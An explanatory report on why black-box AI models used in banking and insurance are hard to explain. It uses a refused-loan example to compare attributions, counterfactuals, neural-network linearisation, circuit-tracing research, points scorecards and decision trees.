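# Black-box AI models, the explanation of their decisions, and repeatability as a fallback

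## What it means to explain an AI decision

A black-box AI model is one whose outputs nobody, including its makers, can trace to reasons a person can follow, even with full access to the model. Banks and insurers now use AI models in decisions about individual customers, so someone will eventually have to explain why a customer got a particular answer. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites industry evidence that explainability is the top issue financial firms raise when they discuss AI with their supervisors (the public authorities that oversee them).

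Engineers have two main ways to explain an AI decision. They can choose a model simple enough for a person to follow its working, or they can run a separate tool that produces an explanation after the model has given its output. For firms that cannot explain a model, Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework offers the fallback of documenting that the model gives the same result for the same case, a property called repeatability. Whether repeatability is a substitute depends on what people want from an explanation, and they want several different things even when the decision is a single refused loan.

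### One refused loan

An applicant has an income of 3,000 a month, a debt ratio of 40% (the share of her income spent on debt payments) and two missed payments on her record. The bank runs these facts through a model, and the result is a refusal.

A model is a calculation that turns facts about a case into an output, here a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. Each fact is a feature, so income, debt ratio and missed payments are three features. Parameters are the numbers in the calculation that determine how each feature affects the output. A computer program sets the parameters during training by going through records of past loans and adjusting them until the scores separate, as well as they can, borrowers who repaid from those who did not.

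Suppose the bank's model is about as simple as a model can be. Every applicant starts with 50 points. The model adds 1 point for each 100 of monthly income, subtracts 1 for each percentage point of debt ratio and subtracts 10 for each missed payment. The bank lends at 30 points or more. The applicant's score is

50 + 30 − 40 − 20 = 20

and she is 10 points short. This toy model has four parameters (50, 1, 1 and 10). The cut-off of 30 isn't one of them: people at the bank chose it, which is easy to forget when everyone talks as if "the model" had refused the loan.

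Real credit models are often bigger. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, gives decision trees (chains of if-then questions) and neural networks (layers of small calculations that feed one another) as examples of what banks use for credit scoring. A deep neural network can have thousands of parameters, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a count of 175 billion for the language model GPT-3. The toy model is useful here because all four of its parameters are visible. If something about the refusal is still unclear, the reason can't be that the model is a black box.

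### Three questions the applicant may ask

She may ask which facts counted. For the toy model, simple arithmetic gives the answer: her debt ratio lowered her score by 40 points, her missed payments lowered it by 20, and her income raised it by 30. An explanation that gives each feature a share of the output is an attribution. These shares are measured from zero, but that baseline is a choice. Measured against a typical borrower who earns 4,500 a month, her income *lowers* her score by 15 points. Both figures are correct, and a bank could honestly print either.

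Or she may ask what would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation answers this question. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define it as the smallest change to the features that would change the output. In the toy model, she would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 30%, with one missed payment instead of two, or with an income of 4,000. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how one weighs 1,000 of income against one missed payment, which is a matter of judgment. The changes also aren't equally useful to her, since she can't go back and make the payment she missed.

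The income figure is also slightly inaccurate because it was calculated with her debt ratio fixed at 40%. If her debts stay the same, the ratio falls as her income rises, and she would reach the approval threshold at about 3,465. A counterfactual that changes one feature and keeps the rest fixed can describe an unrealistic combination of values.

Neither reply can be worked out from the other. If the bank raises its cut-off from 30 points to 35, the attribution stays the same, but the debt ratio she needs drops from 30% to 25%. She could also know that an income of 4,000 would have got her the loan without knowing that, counted from zero, income was the only feature in her favour. Published examples tend to blur the two kinds of reply. In one that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce, a lender tells a customer that it refused her *because* she earned £30,000 a year, and that £45,000 would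 have been enough. The statement about £45,000 is a counterfactual. It doesn't support the "because", which is a claim about which facts counted, since some quite different change might also have worked.

Attributions also leave a gap, because they show how much each factor influenced a decision but not how changing a factor would alter it. The same paper cites an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. She can't work out from this how much a smaller car would lower her premium.

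Her remaining question, whether the bank was right to refuse her, is several questions. Was the record correct, or did a clerk enter one of the missed payments by mistake? Do missed payments predict trouble well enough to deserve 10 points each? Is it fair to use them at all? Would she in particular have repaid? The bank will probably never learn the answer to the last question, because she doesn't get the loan. Neither "40, 20 and 30" nor "a debt ratio of 30% would have been enough" helps answer any of these questions. If somebody proved that the refusal was correct, she would still not know which facts had counted or what to change before she applies again.

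*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives two uses for the reasons behind a decision. A person who thinks the reasoning is flawed can argue against it, and a person who thinks it is sound can change their behaviour to get a better result next time. The first person needs to know which facts counted and to have a ground for saying that they should not have. The second needs the counterfactual, which is how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to change.

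### Explanation and justification

From here on, "explanation" means a statement, in terms a person can follow, of why the model gave a particular output for a particular case. Attributions and counterfactuals are both explanations. A justification is a reason to think the decision was right. A model is interpretable when a person can read the model's computation directly as the explanation of its output, as anyone can with the toy model.

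Explaining a decision is different from justifying it, but the ICO's guidance more or less treats them as the same. It gives the primary aim of explaining a decision as "justifying a particular result" to the person it affects. It then distinguishes two types of explanation. Process-based explanations show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system, while outcome-based explanations set out the reasoning behind the particular result in everyday language. This distinction is more useful than the stated aim, because a bank with a black-box model could give a full process-based explanation (careful data collection, independent testing, a named person who is accountable) and still be unable to tell an applicant truthfully why it refused her.

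An explanation can also undermine the justification for a decision. If the toy model had a fourth feature that deducted 15 points for living in a certain district, the bank could explain fully why it refused the applicant, and that explanation would be her best evidence against the decision. The ICO notes that a person may feel the explanation she receives suggests unfair treatment.

Even people who mostly care about right decisions have a reason to care about explanations, because it is hard to check a decision without one. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for managing AI risk, makes this point about transparency, meaning how much information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair, but it is difficult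 to find out whether an opaque system is either. That seems right, and it carries over to explanations, which are evidence about whether the bank was right but do not settle the question.

### Two words that official bodies use in opposite ways

"Explainability" and "interpretability" are both common terms in this field, but official bodies do not agree on which term means what.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a person can explain a model's output to another person. They associate it with the question "why", as in why the model recommended accepting an application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings, and associate it with "how". Under these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but a model can be explainable without being interpretable, because someone may be able to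 describe its behaviour without understanding its inner workings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add in a note that NIST takes the opposite view. In 2023, NIST associated explainability with "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability with "why" it made the decision and what the output means to the user. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2021) had already tied explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability to whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision.

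*Transparency and Explainability*, from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, defines interpretability as the ability to know both how and why a model performed as it did.

The BIS paper takes its usage from academic work, and that usage fits poorly with the official definitions the paper collects, which are all closer to "how" than to "why". US regulators define explainability by how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's principles refer to people understanding how the system arrived at an outcome, the insurance supervisors to insight into how it makes decisions, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority to understanding a model's workings in non-technical terms. Shortly after defining their terms, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves describe the overarching requirement on banks as one for models to be explainable with regard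 to *how* they arrived at an outcome, which by their own definition is interpretability.

The definition of "explainable" could matter in practice. A bank might run a neural network with a separate tool that reports, after each refusal, the features that seem to have weighed most. If "explainable" means that someone can give a reason for the output, the bank can argue that it complies. If it means a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, which is NIST's wording, a tool that never looks inside the network arguably doesn't qualify. ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Issues AI Lexicon, Risk Framework* reports that the US Treasury released a lexicon in early 2026 meant to give the financial sector common definitions, as a practical tool, not a mandate. NIST is also revising its framework.

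From here on, this report uses these terms much as the BIS paper does. An "explanation" is an account of why a model produced a particular output for a particular case, and an "interpretable" model is one that a person can read directly. Both are matters of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable will often have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent", and that the threshold will depend on the context and on who is assessing the model.

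### One decision, or the whole model

The applicant asked only about her own case. Other people need to know how the model behaves across all applicants. Specialists call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the model's overall behaviour global.

In the toy model, explaining the whole model hardly differs from explaining one decision. The four parameters describe how every applicant is treated, and plugging in this applicant's facts gives her result. This is only true of very simple models. If missed payments counted only against people whose debt ratio is above 35%, and few applicants were in that group, a bank could truthfully report that missed payments had little effect on its decisions overall, even though they led it to reject this applicant.

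The bank's staff need some of each kind of explanation. A loan officer has to give the customer meaningful information, so she needs to understand the local explanation well enough to put it into her own words. She also needs to notice when the output is wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point to US guidance that the business areas using a model should be able to question its assumptions when its outputs don't seem to make sense. That is hard without some idea of how the model normally behaves.

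A supervisor starts from the global side. A single refusal can look reasonable, and explaining it won't show that the bank turns away one group of people far more often than another with the same finances. That pattern appears only across many decisions. Supervisors also want to know how a model behaves under different conditions. Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, examined this, along with what drove the results, when it assessed applications whose decisions firms had to justify to clients, investors or auditors. That much detail would be of little use to the applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's framework for the point that technical explanations may not help an average consumer, and suggest that a counterfactual may work better.

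A bank's legal duty to give reasons may require it to tell a refused applicant less than any of these people would like to know.

### Three senses of "black box"

People call a model a black box for different reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them, as forms of opacity, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016).

One cause of opacity is secrecy. A company or state keeps a model's workings to itself to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. This can affect banks as well as their customers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents only partially understood the AI technologies they used, because the models came from third parties. Another cause is technical illiteracy. If the applicant were given the full source code, she probably couldn't read it, because reading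 code is a specialist skill.

The remaining sense is complexity. A model trained on large amounts of data may combine its features in ways that fit the data well but match no reasoning a person would recognise. Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the scale at which people reason. Even specialists who can see every parameter face this problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work on cognitive load suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

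The remedies differ for each sense of "black box". Disclosure to the public or to an auditor removes secrecy. Education overcomes illiteracy, as does an expert who reads the model for the applicant. Neither disclosure nor expertise does much about complexity. In practice the three overlap, and an outsider may struggle to tell them apart. If the bank refused to publish the toy model and claimed it was too complex to explain, the applicant could not know that the bank was only keeping secret a model that a schoolchild could read. The obstacle is complexity if competent people still cannot state the reasons for her refusal after full disclosure, and otherwise it is secrecy or illiteracy. From here on, "black box" means a model that is complex in this sense.

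## Why some models cannot give reasons for an output

Suppose the bank replaces its four-parameter score with a small neural network and gives an auditor the complete file. She can look up every number in it and redo the refused applicant's calculation on a pocket calculator. If she makes no mistakes, she will get exactly the bank's score. She still won't be able to say why the score is low, even though the bank has withheld nothing and she knows neural networks well.

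### A network with 12,301 parameters

The network receives 20 features, including income, debt ratio, missed payments and the age of the applicant's oldest account. These pass through two "hidden" layers of 100 units each, and then a single output unit produces the score. Each unit is a small calculation that multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

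Each unit in the first layer has 20 weights and a constant, which makes 100 × 21 = 2,100 parameters. Each unit in the second layer receives all 100 results from the first, so that layer has 100 × 101 = 10,100. The output unit has another 101. The total is

2,100 + 10,100 + 101 = 12,301

If a hidden unit's total is below zero, the unit passes on zero instead. Engineers call this a ReLU (rectified linear unit) and say the unit is "on" when its total is positive and "off" otherwise. Without this rule, the extra layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

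Take one unit in the first layer, and suppose that only two of its 20 weights differ from zero:

2 × missed payments + 0.1 × debt ratio − 5

The applicant has two missed payments and a debt ratio of 40%, so the total is 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 and the unit is on. The other 99 units compute their own totals from the same 20 features. The second layer combines those 100 results in 100 different ways, and the output unit combines the second layer's results into a score, say 20 again. The auditor would need about 34 hours to do all 12,100 multiplications at ten seconds each. Each multiplication is easy, but none is recognizable as a reason to refuse a loan.

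### An exact formula that holds only nearby

The auditor can do better than reading the network number by number. Once she knows which of the 200 hidden units are on for this applicant, the ReLU rule has nothing left to decide. Every "off" unit contributes zero and every "on" unit contributes a plain weighted sum, so the whole network shrinks to one weighted sum of the 20 features. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive the formula for any number of layers. With two hidden layers, the 20 coefficients are

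w = W₂ D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀

where W₀, W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights leading into the first layer, the second layer and the output, and D₁ and D₂ are tables that put a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A similar product gives the constant. This is the network's own calculation for the applicant, written in a shorter form, and it involves no approximation.

This formula resembles the toy model, with 20 coefficients instead of three, but it fails as soon as a unit switches on or off. Suppose that each point the unit above passes on lowers the final score by 4. Near the applicant's case, each missed payment then lowers her score by 8 points through this unit, so the formula predicts that a clean record would raise it by 16. But with no missed payments, the unit's total is 0 + 4 − 5 = −1, so the unit switches off and her score rises by only 12. The network has 200 units that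 can switch like this, and a switch in the first layer can change the input to every unit in the second.

The range of possible applicants the formula covers depends on how finely the units divide the space of all possible applicants. In principle 200 units have 2²⁰⁰ on/off patterns, about 10⁶⁰, though most of them can never occur. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves a much lower ceiling for the average network before training, roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of features. In the paper's experiments, the ceiling also held during training. For the bank's network it is 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, which is still very large.

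Real borrowers fall into a tiny part of that space, so it is more useful to count the formulas a network uses for them. Sudjianto and colleagues did this with 9,871 cases of credit data from the scoring company FICO, each with 35 features. They trained a network with four layers of 40 units on 80% of the cases, or about 7,900 borrowers, and found that it used 7,423 different formulas for them, almost one per borrower. They also found that 98.2% of the regions where a single formula applied held either one borrower or only borrowers with the same outcome, and they question how reliable the formulas for such small regions are.

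So the applicant can get a true statement about how a slightly higher income would change her score, but she can't rely on it to predict the effect of larger changes she might plan, such as paying off a loan.

Another of their experiments shows that exact formulas can miss a simple rule. They trained a network to tell which of two circles, one inside the other, each of 2,000 scattered points belonged to. A person would describe the rule in a sentence: points near the centre belong to the inner circle. They broke the trained network down into 530 formulas, none of which describes a circle.

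### Where the reasons get lost

In ordinary software, a rule such as "deduct 10 points for each missed payment" exists because a programmer wrote it, usually for a reason that someone can ask about. The 12,301 numbers were instead set by training, which gave each one a value that, together with the others, reduced the error on past loans. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compare this with evolution, a simple process that produces intricate organisms. Learning its parameters isn't enough to make a model a black box, though, since a program can learn the toy model's parameters in the same way.

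The larger difficulty is that features act in combination. In the unit described above, the debt ratio has no effect until it passes 50% for someone with no missed payments, but it starts to count at 10% for someone with two. How much the debt ratio matters therefore depends on what else is in the file. A person can easily keep one such condition in mind, but 20 features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million combinations in all, and the network can use many of them at once. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) attribute the poor interpretability of deep networks largely to dense connections, which let many features take part in joint effects that are hard to separate.

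The individual units of a network often don't stand for a recognizable concept, such as "overstretched borrower", which makes the network's output harder to explain. A network can spread one concept over many units, which researchers call a distributed representation, and it can use one unit for many unrelated concepts. Suppose concept A raises unit 1, B raises unit 2, and C raises both. The two units can then represent three concepts, as long as A and B rarely occur together, since together they would look like C. But someone who sees that unit 1 is active can't tell from that alone whether it represents A or C. Representing more concepts than there are units is called superposition, and Seet and colleagues regard it as an expected result of training, not a quirk of particular designs. The bank's network may have little use for superposition because it has ten times as many hidden units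 as features, but language models need it because they deal with most of what people write about.

Even after researchers separate the concepts, some of what they find matches nothing in human thinking. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. They found no sign that it carries the one. Some internal components estimated the size of the sum while others computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the model combined the two to get the answer. The researchers mislabelled several of these components at first, even though addition is a very clear task. They also tested twelve texts that the model continues with the word "during" and found no component that was active in all of them. This may partly be an artefact of their tool, because larger versions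 of it split concepts more finely.

Scale makes all the other difficulties worse. At one parameter per second, the auditor could read through the bank's network in under three and a half hours, while GPT-3 would take her about 5,500 years. But scale isn't the root of the problem, since she could read every parameter in the small network and still not know why it produced a given output.

### The argument in four steps

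These causes support an argument that people often leave half-stated when they call a model a black box:

1. A reason has to be short enough for a person to follow.
2. It has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computed.
3. For these models, no known description is both.
4. So nobody can now give the reason for an output.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The first premise seems true, but what counts as "short enough" depends on the reader and how much time she has. Mathematicians can follow proofs that run to hundreds of pages because they can check each step separately and then take it for granted. Length seems to matter less than whether a description can be divided into parts that make sense on their own. The applicant, who has ten minutes to read a letter from the bank, needs far fewer parts than the auditor does, but neither can use 12,301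 weights that mean nothing individually.

The second premise is too strict if it rules out simplification, because every explanation simplifies. Someone who explains the tides by the moon leaves out the sun and the coastline, but has still explained something. A description is faithful enough if it correctly predicts what the model does when the relevant things change. Seet and colleagues cite a formal version of this test, in which researchers alter a part inside the model and check whether the description predicted the effect. Some requirement of faithfulness is still needed, because an explanation can satisfy the person who hears it and still misdescribe the model. Asking a language model for its own reasons doesn't solve this problem, because the answer is just another output.

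The argument depends most on the third premise, which, as stated, is arguably false of the bank's network. The 20-coefficient formula is exact and fits on half a page, but it applies only to a narrow range of inputs. It also isn't the only formula of its kind. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) demonstrates that following different subsets of the hidden units produces different linear explanations of the same input. The premise seems true of the bank's network once it is qualified: no known description is both short enough and faithful *across the changes that people ask about*. For language models, the best evidence against this qualified premise comes from researchers who have tried to produce such descriptions.

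### Circuit tracing

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published circuit tracing, a method intended to recover the steps a language model takes between reading a text and producing the next token (a word or part of a word). Ameisen and colleagues describe the method, and Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers start by training a second network to imitate parts of the first. Its units number up to 30 million, and the training penalises two things: straying from the original's internal results, and having many units active at once. In the largest version, only about 235 of the 30 million are active on an average token. Because so few are active together, each has a better chance of standing for a single concept, and the researchers label it by reading passages of text that activate it. (They call these units "features", a different sense of the word from the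 items in a loan file.)

Next they take one text and freeze the parts of the model that would make the arithmetic nonlinear, including the attention patterns, which control how information moves from one token to another. They also add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original model, so that the calculation gives exactly the original output for that text. Freezing has the same effect as knowing which units are on in the bank's network. One unit's direct influence on another is then a simple product, the first unit's activity times a weight. A program draws a graph of these influences. Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so the program discards the units that hardly affect the output, and people group the rest by meaning.

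The graph at this stage is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by intervening in that model. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed a group of Dallas units activating a group of Texas units, which together with units for "capital" led to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model uses the Texas step, but that step only partly explains the answer, because the graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

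People can sometimes explain why a neural network gave an output. For example, the explanation that a model answered "Austin" because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas is short and passed a test of faithfulness.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They were judging their own method on their own company's model, and they say they chose the published examples from among the successes. Ameisen and colleagues also found limits in a smaller 18-layer model. When they ran the imitation without any corrections, on texts where the original was right but not very confident, its first choice of next token matched the original's half the time. When they disturbed the corrected imitation and the original in the same way,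 the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the layers after that.

Shortening a graph also has a drawback, which Ameisen and colleagues illustrate by pruning the graph for one text to four sizes. The completeness score is the share of the important inputs in the graph that come from labelled units rather than unexplained corrections.

| Units and other nodes kept | Completeness score |
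|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A patient specialist might follow an account with 27 nodes, but that account omits over 40% of what matters. The first two premises are in tension in this example.

An explanation of a model's output sometimes leaves out the step people most want explained. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose (B), 1945. The graph traced this choice to units that mark option (B) as the correct answer, but it did not show how the model identified that option as correct. That step depended on the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and therefore cannot explain. Similarly, if a bank told an applicant that the network refused her because it had classed her as a bad risk, she still would not know why it had classed her that way.

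### What the work of 2026 adds

Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of model, helped by Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which let outsiders trace models with public parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take both images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to an image generator. When all 32 targeted components were replaced with imitations, the generator produced qualitatively the same pictures, though not identical ones.

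Similar pictures don't prove a similar process. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests cross-layer transcoders, the kind of imitation network that Anthropic used, on a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew. The paper reports that the imitation could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The outputs still matched, but the graph showed a route that the toy model had never taken. The penalty on having many active units, which is meant to keep the descriptions short, encouraged this, so trying to make an account easy to follow can make it unfaithful. The evidence that the same thing happens in real language models is still preliminary.

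Another approach is to look for the part of a model that is already readable. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a technique that finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then list which of these patterns are active at any moment. When they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

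These patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, but when the researchers removed them, the model's multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Fluent writing and simple fact-finding went on much as before, so they must rely on activity the technique doesn't read. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French but, when asked to continue the passage, still wrote fluent Spanish. An observer who explained that continuation from the readable patterns alone would have got it wrong. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also describes the technique as approximate and, in its basic form, limited to concepts that fit in a single token.

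The third premise therefore still holds for most outputs but is false for some. It is also unclear how much of the progress would apply to the refused loan. A label like "Texas" is easy to check against text, but a credit network's internal quantities are blends of income, debts and account ages, and there may be no word for them.

### A limit of principle or of technique?

Lindsey and colleagues give some support to the pessimists. They write that their most consistent finding is the massive complexity behind even simple responses, which apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe faithfully. If the world a model learned from is full of small irregularities, an accurate model may have to contain them, and no summary will remove them.

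A rough count supports this. If the bank stores each of its 12,301 parameters in 32 bits, the file holds about 394,000 bits. A statement of 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, carries at most about 1,330 bits. There are far more possible networks than possible statements, so for nearly all parameter settings, no such statement could specify exactly what the network does. Different settings can produce the same scores, but this overlap is unlikely to make up the difference.

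This only rules out a short and exact account of the whole model for an arbitrary setting of its parameters, and training doesn't produce arbitrary settings. One sentence described quite well what the network that separated the two circles had learned, even though the network needed 530 formulas. The applicant also only wants to know about one decision, and a short, nearly faithful explanation of it may exist even if nobody has a method for finding it.

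For single decisions, the limit seems to come from current techniques. Several of the known failures have identifiable causes, such as the frozen attention patterns, and Lindsey and colleagues call their method a stepping stone that they expect to replace. But nobody has shown that every output has a short, faithful explanation, and some outputs may depend on thousands of small influences with no main one. If the bank's refusal was one of these, better tools would let the bank tell the applicant that, but she would still not have a reason she could use.

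## How explainability differs from one class of model to another

A bank that can't explain a neural network could use another class of model, meaning another general form of calculation. Its staff could score the applicant on a printed card, put her file through a chain of questions or look up what happened to similar borrowers. The choice affects what the bank can truthfully tell her. ICO's *Task 3*, a further part of the UK regulator's guidance, lists eleven techniques as broadly interpretable and four as broadly black boxes. It adds the almost equally important caveat that the interpretability of regressions and trees depends on the number of features.

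"Interpretable" also covers more than one property. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three tests of whether people can understand a model:

- Simulatability: can a person take the applicant's facts and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time?
- Decomposability: does each part of the model (every feature, parameter and step) have a meaning that someone could put into words?
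- Algorithmic transparency: do engineers understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, for example that it always settles on the same parameters?

Researchers have no agreed way to score a model on these tests. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no set protocol for measuring simulatability, the test that sounds easiest to score. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's true output, while the paper's own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Researchers also use the terms differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the steps by which a finished model produces its output. Below, the term has Lipton's meaning and refers to training.

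### Points scores and logistic regression

Suppose the bank prints its original four-parameter score as a card for loan officers, and tidies it a little on the way. Everyone starts at 50. The officer adds 10 points per 1,000 of monthly income, subtracts 1 for each percentage point of debt ratio above 20, and subtracts 10 per missed payment. The applicant's score is

50 + 30 − 20 − 20 = 40

and the pass mark is now 50. For anyone with a debt ratio of 20% or more, this is the old rule with 20 points added to both the score and the pass mark. She is still 10 points short, and a debt ratio of 30%, or one missed payment fewer, would still have got her the loan.

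The attribution has changed, though, because the card now measures debt from a baseline of 20% instead of zero. Her debt ratio used to take 40 points off her score and now takes off 20, the same as her missed payments. A letter naming the biggest factor against her would now have to name both, although the rule gives the same result for her as before.

The card passes all three tests. Anyone can do the sum, each line has a plain meaning, and the usual way of setting the points, logistic regression, is old and well understood. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe the connection: a feature's points are its coefficient in the regression, and the total goes through the logistic function to become a probability. With the bank's points on their own scale, that is

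P(repays) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

where a and b convert points into log-odds. (Odds are the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default.) Lenders often choose b so that a round number of points doubles the odds. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, use 20 points. If the bank does the same, and 50 points stand for odds of 9 to 1, the pass mark means a 90% chance of repayment. Ten points fewer divide the odds by the square root of 2, which leaves about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. So the bank turned her down for being an 86% prospect when it wanted 90%.

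In the logistic regression model, a missed payment always divides the odds of repayment by 1.41, regardless of the borrower's other details, but its effect on the probability varies. It lowers a 90% probability to 86% and a 50% probability to 41%. ICO's *Annexe 2* rates logistic regression as slightly less interpretable than linear regression for this reason. The difference is unlikely to matter to the applicant, because the points can still be added up.

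Real cards look much like the toy one. Poretschkin and Naeven built theirs from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, and two of its lines apply to the applicant. A monthly income of up to 3,000 scores −4, and one above 10,000 scores +5. A borrower who has never been 30 to 59 days late with a payment scores +8, one late payment scores −13, and two or more score −29. Her two missed payments would therefore lower her score by 37 points compared with a clean record, while her income would lower it by only 9 compared with the top bracket. Because the card is readable, its oddities are easy to find. A missing income scores +2, so she would score 6 points higher by leaving her income blank. The card gives these points because people with no recorded income defaulted less often in the data (5.5%) than the lowest earners (8.8%), but that doesn't make awarding them a good idea.

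Each bracket's points start from a quantity called weight of evidence. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) gives the standard formula:

WoE = ln(share of all repayers in the bracket / share of all defaulters in the bracket)

In Poretschkin and Naeven's training data, the bracket for incomes up to 2,692 held 13.1% of the repayers and 17.6% of the defaulters, so its weight is ln(0.131/0.176), or about −0.30. The regression multiplies this weight by a coefficient, and the final scaling turns the product into points.

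A bracket has the same weight in every file, which keeps the scorecard short but limits what it can express. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that using 85% of one's available credit counts the same in a fifteen-year file with no arrears as in a two-year file with recent ones. A loan officer would probably treat those two people differently.

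The reason the bank gives is also exact only for the card it chose. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes a method that finds a large collection of about equally accurate cards, each with few features and small whole-number points. Another card from the same collection might have refused the same applicant for different reasons. Ustun and Rudin also warn that rounding coefficients into whole-number points can make predicted risk match actual risk less closely, in ways that are hard to repair.

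### Decision trees and rule lists

In a decision tree, each answer determines the next question. Here is a small one for the bank:

- Is monthly income at least 4,000?
  - Yes: are there two or more missed payments? If so, refuse. If not, lend.
  - No: are there two or more missed payments?
    - Yes: refuse.
    - No: is the debt ratio above 35%? If so, refuse. If not, lend.

The bank refuses the applicant because her income is below 4,000 and she has missed two or more payments. These two conditions make up her path through the decision tree, and that path is the explanation. It involves no sum, and the decision did not use her debt ratio.

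A program chooses the questions by looking for splits that separate good borrowers from bad. One common measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the proportion of each outcome in a group. Suppose 20 of 100 past borrowers defaulted, which gives an entropy of 0.72. Asking whether a borrower missed two or more payments splits them into a group of 20, of whom 12 defaulted (entropy 0.97), and a group of 80, of whom 8 defaulted (0.47). The average entropy, weighted by group size, is now 0.57, so the question reduces entropy by 0.15. The program tries the available questions, keeps the one with the largest reduction and repeats the process inside each group. Each step is simple, but choosing the best question at each step may not produce the best tree, and finding the smallest tree that fits the data is computationally hard.

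The path through a decision tree gives the reason for a decision, but it can also include conditions that didn't affect the outcome. In this tree, the bank refuses everyone with two or more missed payments, whatever their income, so the income condition on the applicant's path was irrelevant. If the bank sends her the path as its reason, she may spend a year raising her income to 4,000 and be refused again. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found such conditions in trees from many learning programs, in textbook examples, and even in provably optimal trees.

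Asking about missed payments first would fix her letter, but the tree would still give other applicants unnecessary reasons. Someone with one missed payment, an income of 3,000 and a debt ratio of 30% would get the loan by a path that includes "income below 4,000", even though a low income can't have helped. No order of these three questions avoids the problem, because enough income and low enough debt are each sufficient for someone with a decent payment record, some people have both, and a tree has to ask about one before the other. Izza and colleagues prove that the number of unnecessary conditions can be arbitrarily large for some functions, and conclude that trees shouldn't be called interpretable if the word means short explanations.

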